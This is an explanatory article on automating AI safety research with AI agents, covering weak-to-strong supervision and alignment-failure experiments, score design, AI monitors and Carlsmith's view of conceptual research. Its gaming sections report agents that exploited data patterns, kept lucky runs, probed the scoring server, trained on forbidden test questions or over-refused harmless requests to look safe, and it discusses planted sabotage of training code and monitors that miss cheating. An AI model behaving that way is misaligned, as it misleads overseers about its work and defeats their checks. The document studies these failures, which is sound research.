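# The limits of AI assistance in safety research beyond experiments on language models

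## How AI agents run experiments on language models, and how other safety work differs

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals nobody intended. Much of their work now consists of experiments on language models, the kind of AI system behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. As of 2026, AI agents can carry out whole cycles of these experiments, proposing a method, training a model with it, reading the score and trying again. Safety research also includes mathematical theory, arguments about how disasters might unfold, the drafting of laws and company rules, and work on machines such as cars and robots. Researchers disagree about how much of this other work AI can take over, and much of the disagreement stems from the features that make language-model experiments so easy to repeat.

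### Language models and agents

A language model is an AI system that developers train mainly to predict and produce text. During training, the model receives a passage and computes a probability for each word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next a little more likely. According to a UK government discussion paper on frontier AI, models develop sophisticated capabilities from this training alone if the text is varied enough. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Many safety experiments change post-training and observe the results.

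An AI agent is a language model set up to take many steps by itself. Software around the model treats some of its text as commands, runs them and feeds the results back. The model can then write a program, run it, read any error messages and fix the errors. An agent can also do research on another language model, usually a smaller one that is cheap to train.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose the fault to fix is sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users by agreeing with them even when they are wrong. A user asks a small chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user replies that it is surely Sydney, and the chatbot agrees. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system the researchers built in which agents work on such faults. The example here is a simplified version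 of that system.

Before the agent starts, people define the fault as a specific behaviour, here giving in to a user's stated belief when it is false. They pick several tests, each a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and measure how the untrained model does on them. They also set limits. For instance, the agent may not train the small model on the test questions or have it copy a stronger model.

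The agent then reads earlier work on sycophancy and proposes a method. It might collect questions that the small model answers correctly, add a user's objection to each, and have the small model write two replies, one that stands by the answer and one that gives in to the objection. Training would make the first reply more likely and the second less likely. The agent writes the code for this, and a separate AI monitor checks it against the rules. Training a model of about two billion weights takes roughly half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program, the evaluator, runs the tests on the trained model and returns a score. The agent reads the score, looks at what other agents have tried on the same fault, and proposes the next method.

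The score itself is simple arithmetic. For each test the evaluator computes what share of the possible improvement the method has achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

If the model stood firm in 40% of cases before training and 55% afterwards, the method has closed (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or a quarter, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combine several tests with the geometric mean. For three tests, the evaluator multiplies the three shares together and takes the cube root. A method that closes half the gap on each of two tests and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas its ordinary average would be a third. This means the agent cannot score well by fixing one form of flattery and leaving another unchanged.

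Two further checks guard against misleading gains. First, the designers keep a held-out test from the agent during development and use it to see whether the improvement carries over to a different kind of material. Second, the evaluator rejects a method if the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following fall too far, since a model that stops flattering but can no longer do arithmetic is not an improvement.

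The experimental loop is the cycle of proposing a method, running it, scoring the result and trying again. It suits outcome-gradable problems, where a program can score a solution by its results. The loop is part of empirical alignment research, the use of experiments on AI systems to learn how to make them behave as intended.

### Four conditions

The loop works well when researchers can run what they study at will, results come quickly enough to guide the next attempt, the score tracks what matters, and people can survive and correct mistakes.

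Researchers can usually run experiments on a language model at will, because the model is a file. They can copy it, ask it the same question a thousand times, train one copy while keeping another for comparison, and go back to the original if training damages the copy. Results usually come quickly too. If each attempt takes half an hour of training, a handful of agents working in parallel can test more than a hundred methods in two days. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and Chen and colleagues expect that researchers would need many such long runs to observe them reliably.

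It is harder to tell whether the score reflects what matters. Nobody can directly measure how honest a model will be with millions of users over the coming year, so researchers measure a proxy instead. A model can score well on a proxy without having the quality it stands for. For example, if the user is wrong in every question of a flattery test, a model that contradicts everybody will get full marks. Good designers add questions in which the user is right, but they can only fix the gaps they have thought of. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for how a model would misbehave in real use, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

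Some work has no good proxy. An overall safety assessment, for example, uses all the evidence to judge how likely a new AI system is to be safe. That evidence comes from many tests that may share the same blind spot, and no answer key exists. If people's judgement on such a question is also systematically wrong, the question is what researchers call a hard-to-supervise task, one that has no clear criteria of success and on which human approval is a poor guide.

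How much harm a mistake does depends on where it happens. If a two-billion-weight model is spoiled in a laboratory, the researcher deletes it and loses half an hour of computing. A mistake matters more when a company builds the method into a product, or cites the experiment as evidence that a far more capable model is safe to release. Even then, people can try to fix a fault they can see, but they have no reason to try again if they don't notice the error. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that agents are likely to produce safety research that looks convincing but contains undetected systematic errors, even if the agents don't want to sabotage it. They think researchers cannot count on repeated attempts to remove such errors. How common the errors would be in practice is disputed.

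### Four other kinds of safety work

Theoretical safety research is mathematical and conceptual work on agency, goals, oversight and related ideas, done largely without experiments. One branch, agent foundations, seeks exact definitions and theorems about agents and their goals. A typical task is to prove when a machine would accept being switched off. In a well-known toy problem, the off-switch game, a machine is designed to benefit its owner and can take an action whose value to the owner, U, is unknown to the machine. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the owner decide. If the owner always judges U correctly, the owner will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is always at least as much as the value of acting at once or switching off.

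Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6 if the owner always judges correctly. If the owner is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is also worth 2, and the machine no longer has a reason to prefer it. The theorist has to find the exact conditions under which such a result holds and prove it. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm the proof, but it can't show that a real AI system resembles the machine in the theorem.

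A different task is to develop a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about. For example, if an AI company lets agents write the training code for its next model, an analyst might consider whether an agent could plant a flaw that makes the next model behave badly. The analyst would list the access the agent would need, the points at which a reviewer might look, and the traces that tampering would leave. Researchers can test part of this by planting a flaw on purpose and seeing whether reviewers find it. It is much harder to test whether the list has missed a way to plant the flaw, or whether some future system would attempt any of this. Such work counts as conceptual research where people have to judge it by argument alone because neither experiment nor formal proof can check it in time.

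Governance research studies the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that could manage AI risks. One task is to draft a rule that requires outside audits before an AI company releases a new model. The drafter has to decide who chooses and pays the auditor, which models the rule covers, what the auditor may inspect, and what happens after a bad finding. Each choice changes how people behave. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and a rule that covers only models above a certain size gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The drafter can study audits in finance or aviation, but can't observe how this rule affects AI companies until a government has adopted it, perhaps years later. Even then, the drafter can't test a different version in the same country under the same conditions.

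The last example is a driving system that takes in camera images and outputs steering and braking commands. Like robot controllers, game-playing agents and protein models, it is a non-language system, meaning that its main inputs and outputs are not text. Engineers can test it in a simulator, where they can have a child step out from behind a parked car ten thousand times overnight, with small variations. An agent can run the experimental loop inside the simulator much as it does on a language model. But the simulator only approximates real children and wet roads, so engineers also need to test the system on tracks and public roads. Those tests can't be sped up, and serious crashes are so rare that driving a short distance without one is little evidence that the system is safe.

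Against the four conditions, the five tasks look roughly like this:

| Task | Runs at will | Quick results | Score tracks what matters | Mistakes correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a language model flatter less | Yes | Usually | Partly, through proxies | Yes in the laboratory, less surely after release |
| Proving a theorem about switching off | Yes, on paper | Checking a formal proof is quick, finding one may be slow | For the proof, yes; for its fit to real machines, no score exists | Errors in the proof, yes; a poor definition may go unnoticed |
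| Working out a threat model | Only some parts | Rarely | No agreed score | Uncertain, since a missed route may show only through harm |
| Drafting an audit rule | No | No, often years | Weakly | Slowly, by amending the rule |
| Testing a driving system | In a simulator | In a simulator | Partly, since simulators differ from roads | In a simulator; a crash on the road can kill |

### What agents do in AI research in late 2026

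The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair the software that research depends on, and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing. AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation" and reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which AI develops better AI without needing human intervention. AISI considers the extent and speed of the change uncertain.

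OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work.

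Agents' performance varies considerably by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). These figures describe AI research in general, but safety experiments use many of the same skills, and OpenAI cites the prospect of automated safety research as one reason for pursuing the work.

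*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a workshop where experts reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. The report warns that new data may not settle the question, because the participants start from different assumptions about how AI research works. AI's present abilities are clearer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) say that AI can do software engineering, create datasets and make open-ended improvements on a defined measure. The last of these is the skill that the experimental loop requires. The obvious gap Owen and Bye name is carrying a research project from beginning to end.

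## The view that safety problems should be turned into scored experiments

If AI agents are good at improving a defined measure, researchers could get more safety research out of them by defining more measures. Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jiaxin Wen take this view. All three have worked on automated safety research at Anthropic or with its support. They accept that much safety work has no score today, but they think researchers could score more of it, and that agents working on the scored problems may find methods that help with the rest.

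### The case for scores

Leike gave an early version of the argument in 2022, while working at OpenAI, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that in conceptual work on alignment it is unclear when anyone is making progress. The best sign is whether other researchers think so, and they largely disagree. He argued that many problems become easier once researchers have a system that works at all and a proxy that tells them whether a change has improved it, because they can then try many small changes and keep the ones that help. Leike expected every proxy to break down if people optimised it for long enough, but he thought some would be useful for a while before researchers needed a better one.

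Leike also argued that judging research is usually easier than producing it, so people could leave most of the production to AI and concentrate on checking. He cited NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike made an exception for work designed to deceive. A malicious AI could hide a flaw in training code that a reviewer would not know to look for.

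In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike named several areas of safety research that already had a measure. For example, researchers test how well a company's model behaves by having one AI act out scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and another AI grade the transcripts. Where no measure exists, he suggested writing a rubric, letting agents optimise for it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit. He conceded that agents may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, but argued that they could try many more ideas than a person would and repeat the most interesting results. He added that decisions needing taste take up only a small part of researchers' time.

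Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, made a similar case for auditing, the search for faults in a model's goals and behaviour. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. If Ngo is right, agents could keep getting better at reducing flattery, as the tests define it, while researchers still lacked the concept they needed to understand a more serious fault. That is a reason not to rely on scores for everything, but a much weaker objection to using them on problems that researchers can already define, as the experiments so far have done.

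### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given one such problem to a team of agents. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is a model of a future one in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model stands in for the person and a larger one for the capable AI. The small model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and researchers train the larger model on those labels. If the larger model simply copies the labels, mistakes included, it does no better than the small one. A good training method would use the flawed labels to bring out abilities that the larger model already has and the small one lacks.

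The score for this is called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the student scores when researchers train it on correct labels instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of questions and the ceiling is 80%. A result of 0.23 then means the student reaches 60 + 0.23 × 20, or 64.6%. A result of 0.97 means 79.4%, almost as good as training on correct labels. The student would still get about a fifth of the questions wrong, because the measure is relative to the 80% ceiling.

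Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, two openly available models with about half a billion and four billion weights. They picked this pair because the gap between the two was large, the teacher was still better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the student had to pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred. One test set came from the same public collections as the training examples, and the other came from different collections, to check whether the student had learned more than the quirks of its training data.

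To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, without access to the correct labels, and sent its student's answers to a remote server that returned a score. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

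The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also made them worse. Agents that chose their own steps would often test a hunch with a small experiment before committing to a full training run, and the fixed sequence prevented this.

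Most of the methods that the agents found are fairly easy to understand. One, which scored 0.75, uses the way the student groups similar examples before any training. If the teacher has labelled an example differently from its close neighbours, the label is probably wrong, so the method trains the student only on the half of the examples whose labels fit best. Another, which scored 0.78, uses the teacher's confidence and the student's own predictions to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example. It corrects the labels accordingly, trains the student on them, and then uses the improved student to correct them again. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

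The difference between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates how much better the agents are than people. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, against the agents' 800. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this made the test set more like practice material, so some of the gain may come from fitting that particular set.

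### Whether the methods carry over

A better test is whether the methods work on tasks that the agents never practised on. The researchers had kept back two such tasks, judging whether answers to maths problems are right and whether programs are correct. They applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to both, changing only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which is still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own judgement before training, and the student was much worse at judging code than maths.

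Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training systems. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This was the method that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the one that scored 0.97 would have done better. They suspect their set-up was at fault, because it asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two replies, and preferences expressed that way were too weak to correct the labels. Still, they think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were found on, and transfer only where those features are present.

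The most ambitious part of the argument depends on transfer. Wen and colleagues think that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents work on problems that have no score. Anthropic's example is scoping a research project, which no program can grade but on which people can give rough, fallible opinions. Researchers could treat those opinions as labels from a weak teacher and use the new method to train a model with better judgement than theirs. That model's judgement could then serve as the score, and agents could run the experimental loop on research planning much as they now run it on flattery.

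Nobody has correct labels for research planning, so the performance gap recovered can't be calculated there. Researchers would have to trust the method because it had worked on tasks with known answers. But the method that did well on chat and maths failed on code, where the student's own judgement was poor, and the researchers could see this only because they had the answers. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) identifies a related danger, that the student can become confidently wrong on exactly the examples where the teacher is unsure. A good average can hide such errors. The paper finds that they are associated with high variance in the student's predictions, which might serve as an early warning. That would help, but it falls far short of the guarantee *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asks for, that researchers can either predict how a method generalises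 or evaluate the hard task itself.

Leike reported in January that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite concentrating on them for much of 2025. But he thinks people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, and that they would still be able to read and understand its work. Such a model could then work on aligning systems far beyond human ability.

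### Ten alignment failures

Unlike weak-to-strong supervision, most faults in a model's behaviour have no single natural score. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could make progress on such faults by using several imperfect tests at once. Their system is the one behind the earlier example of the flattering chatbot. They ran it on ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). The models the agents tried to fix had two to seven billion weights.

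For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, without results. It could not change the paper afterwards, so it could not invent a rationale to suit the score. One monitor checked the code against the rules, and a second checked that the code did what the paper described.

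Each failure had three to five tests, and their scores were combined with a geometric mean, so one weak result lowered the combined score sharply. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one test and 33% on another, but its combined score was about a quarter because it did much worse on the remaining test. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures.

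The improvements largely carried over to other tests and larger models. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI makes up scenarios and talks to the model over several turns, and another rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In this test, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

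However, methods that ranked higher did not always produce safer models. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on four methods from different points in the ranking. On deception, where a lower score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top made no measurable difference. With only four methods, they could not tell whether the gains had stopped or only slowed down.

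The methods also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The evaluator accepted these methods because its sample was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, though it could rule out a collapse in ability.

Unlike in April, a trial on a production model went well. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, after the company's full training, had closed 72%. The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was working on the same ten failures that the researchers then measured, so this is not evidence that 2,400 examples could replace the company's alignment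 training as a whole. The study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also narrowed the claim in its title. It was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year's experience in the field and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The study's team turned the ideas into code and scored them with the same evaluator. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

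The comparison was uneven because the agents got a score after every attempt, while the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. This matters a great deal when one test that shows no improvement brings the whole score to zero, because a researcher who knew which test it was might fix the idea in an afternoon. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

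The agents' figure is also the highest score among about 150 methods, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 58% on average. Chen and colleagues point out this bias.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. This compares the best methods from the agents' searches with typical human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller lead.

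Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The price makes this attractive, since an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use and the study paid its human researchers $150. Starting from a researcher's idea didn't seem to help the agents either, since thirty runs that did so performed about as well as thirty that didn't. But every run began with a survey of published human research, and the agents relied heavily on it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique.

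### Gaming the score

The agents in the April study did not always solve the problem they were given. Some found patterns in the data that correlated with the right answers, so the student needed neither its teacher nor any understanding of the task. Others kept the luckiest of many similar runs, or used the scoring server to learn about the answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low. Tests on different data were not a complete safeguard, since some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code data scored well on those tests too.

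Agents also behave this way in other laboratories' experiments. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to raise a small model's score on a given test. It is not allowed to train the model on the test questions or substitute a different model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that agents in *PostTrainBench* did both. *PostTrainBench* uses an AI judge to look for such violations, and any run the judge catches gets the untrained model's score.

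Chen and colleagues made gaming harder by having agents submit a trained model instead of a list of answers and by never showing them the test questions. An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 runs, and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none produced a method that the study reports.

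The true rate may be higher, since AI monitors miss some gaming. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, collected 169 records of research runs that contained gaming, most of it planted for the test, and had AI monitors pick out the commands responsible. Half of the records had at least 264 commands, and typically only one command in a record was at fault. The best monitor scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of gaming commands it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Chen and colleagues' monitor had an easier task, because it only had to detect whether a run contained cheating. It also helped that their agents did not try hard to hide their cheating and often wrote down what they were doing. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

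Keeping the deciding score hidden from an AI agent seems to reduce gaming. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had an AI system rewrite a research agent's code over eight days. The research agent could see one set of scores, but the system kept a rewrite only if it improved results on data that the research agent never saw. On a separate family of tasks, the rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that. An agent that people had developed over two years gamed the score 39% of the time. Even at 32%, someone still has to check the results.

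### Who designs the measures

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August study contains some of the best evidence for this. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single test for prompt injection, a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. The agents did what the score rewarded, but the score was too narrow to measure resistance to prompt injection in general.

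A score can also reward the wrong thing. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion weights, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The best submission that the researchers accepted scored 22, and the best one they rejected scored 48. The rejected model looked safer mainly because it refused more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had added a check for this in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 failed this one. If the researchers had not thought of it, the agents' search would have ended with a less useful model and a much higher score.

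Agents are not yet good at designing measures by themselves. Li and colleagues asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build tests for other research agents. Working alone, it produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the test was too easy to distinguish a good agent from a better one. When a person described the aim in one sentence, Opus 5 scored 83 and 91 on the two resulting tests. When a person gave detailed instructions and chose the source material, the scores fell to 66 and 84. The unaided result comes from a single run, each test had only ten tasks, and Li and colleagues expect agents to improve. They think nobody yet knows how to delegate the judgement of which problems are worth measuring.

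In the April and August studies, people made that judgement. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public tests, and for each picked a small model that showed the fault clearly but had room to improve. New or very rare faults have no tests, so agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast such faults, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new fault into a test.

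People also built the measures. Before accepting a test, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the answer key was right and that the test brought out the fault rather than confusion. Wen and colleagues balanced their coding data so that a model could not guess whether a program was correct from the difficulty of the problem. People set the rules against cheating too. In August an AI monitor did most of the reading, but the researchers had told it what to count as cheating.

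## The view that experiments should be automated first and conceptual work later

Scores help only with problems that somebody knows how to score. For the rest, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) that researchers first hand over to AI the safety work that experiments or proofs can check. They would then use a great deal of that work to find out how far they can trust AI on questions that people can judge only by argument.

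The goal is an AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith, borrowing from Leike, calls this an alignment MVP, short for "minimum viable product". He thinks people should aim for it before they try to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. A safe superintelligence could also do alignment research, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build, and he expects it to be much easier. He also expects AI to speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. If safety research still moves at human speed when that happens, it will probably fall behind. An alignment MVP could work under supervision, with people reading its research as it appears and stepping in only when they see a problem.

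### Three ways of checking research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. They check the easiest kind mainly by asking whether a number improved, such as a measure of how well a language model predicts internet text. Some alignment research is of this kind, including attempts to reduce how often a model flatters users or cheats on its tasks.

He calls the second kind normal science. A biologist reviewing a colleague's experiment asks whether it was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what to try next. Scientists can't settle these questions with a single number, but they have made clear progress and recognised experts largely agree. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which let scientists keep testing ideas against new data, and to formal methods (mathematics and logic). He thinks work is harder to judge in fields that have less of either. Neuroscientists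 have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions.

To Carlsmith, much alignment research looks like normal science. For example, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. Researchers can test competing explanations for this result, because each predicts what will happen with other models or other training data. They can also read and change all of a model's weights, and their experiments run at computer speed. He therefore thinks alignment experiments are about as easy to judge as work in physics or biology, though harder to judge than work that can be measured with a simple score.

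The third kind is conceptual research, which people have to judge by thinking and arguing because neither experiments nor formal methods help much at the time. His main examples are philosophy, speculation about the long-term future, and some political debates. In alignment, he includes threat models, overall strategies, and the argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

This definition doesn't depend on how much thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A forecast of how governments will treat AI in 2040 may take far less insight, but it counts because the answer will come too late to help people who must rely on the forecast now.

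Work can also shift from conceptual to empirical over time. In 2018 researchers proposed debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They could run only a few toy experiments, so people had to assess the idea mostly by thinking about it. Now that language models can argue, researchers can test debate properly, and Carlsmith would count the same proposal as empirical if somebody made it today.

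A single paper can contain both kinds of work. A proof checker can confirm a theorem about agents, but not that its definition of an agent matches what people mean by the word. Carlsmith treats the definition as conceptual work and thinks it is often the main contribution of mathematical work on alignment.

Carlsmith worries about conceptual research mainly because people have a poor record of judging it and so may not be able to tell good work from bad. Philosophers agree reasonably well on which papers are good, but much less on who is right. Alignment researchers don't even agree on which alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standards an "expert-level" AI should meet. Carlsmith leaves open whether AI will be bad at conceptual research. In 2025 he found the leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he notes that an AI doing philosophy doesn't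 have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Two objections to the categories

A commenter on the essay objected that normal science already depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had wanted to know how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal each other, and found estimates of about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. The commenter believed that the 1-millisecond estimate came from measuring how fast the chemical disappears from the gap between the cells and assuming that reabsorption removes it, when most of it actually drifts away.

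Repeating the two measurements would not reveal this mistake, because each would give the same result as before. A scientist who trusted only experiments might conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. To find the error, somebody has to suspect that one of the experiments isn't measuring what the experimenters think it is. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to have the same fault.

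Carlsmith agreed that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking. But once somebody has suggested the explanation, scientists can probably test it. For instance, they could block reabsorption with a drug and see whether the chemical still disappears within a millisecond. His category covers only work that has no such test available.

That answers the objection to the definition, but the example still matters for the plan to automate experiments first. If an AI learns to do well on experiments without learning to question what they measure, it will be a poor empirical researcher too. The commenter found this partly hopeful, because companies that want AI to do science will have to make it better at conceptual thinking. Carlsmith agreed, but pointed out that people will still have trouble judging what the AI produces in research that looks more like philosophy.

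Another commenter thought the three categories were a distraction and that only ease of checking matters. This commenter argued that in sciences such as geology, people with good judgement often see the answer early from indirect evidence, then collect direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. In the commenter's view, philosophers have no such way to end an argument, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can advance and hire others who agree.

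Carlsmith accepted that ease of checking is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to explain what makes some work easier to check, since otherwise nobody could say why alignment might be harder to automate than other fields. The two seem to disagree mostly about presentation. A sliding scale describes some cases better, such as research that takes enormous resources to test. In Carlsmith's own example, if the ordinary way of training language models produced deceptive ones, researchers might have to try many different ways of training them from scratch, which could take a great deal of computing.

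### Judging the work and judging how it came about

People who can't fully check a piece of research can still examine how it was produced. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader can try to follow the claims and judge whether they are right (output-focused evaluation), or consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it (process-focused evaluation).

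Most judgements combine the two. In another of his examples, a suspect called Bob gives a detailed and consistent alibi, and a detective believes it partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. Suppose the detective initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob is honest. If honest people tell a story this good 80% of the time and liars 5% of the time, hearing it raises the probability to 94%. But a superintelligent Bob could invent such a story as easily as an honest person could remember one, so hearing the same story should leave the detective at 50%.

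People can check a few kinds of output while knowing almost nothing about how they were produced. If an AI says that two numbers multiply to give a third, anyone can multiply them and see. Research can rarely be checked this way. When people review a colleague's paper, they usually assume that the colleague was trying to do good work and not just to please the reviewer. They may have much weaker grounds for assuming this about an AI, so they need to check its output more carefully.

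AI can help with the checking through scalable oversight, which includes methods such as splitting a review into smaller tasks or having two AIs debate a paper's claims. Carlsmith doesn't know how far these methods will go. He doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided up the job and listened to AIs debate the research. The first stage of his plan is less demanding, because the human experts would be judging an AI roughly as good as themselves.

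Process-focused evaluation depends on predicting how an AI will behave on work that people can't check. Suppose physicists can grade problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will do well on the third. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of its goals.

One reader of the essay pointed out a weakness in the physics test. An AI might learn to do research that looks good to people rather than good alignment research. The two could be the same on the first two levels and differ only on the third, where nobody can see the difference. A partial remedy is to use hard problems whose answers somebody else knows, and to hide those answers from the judges. Several of the experiments in Carlsmith's second stage do this.

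### The two stages

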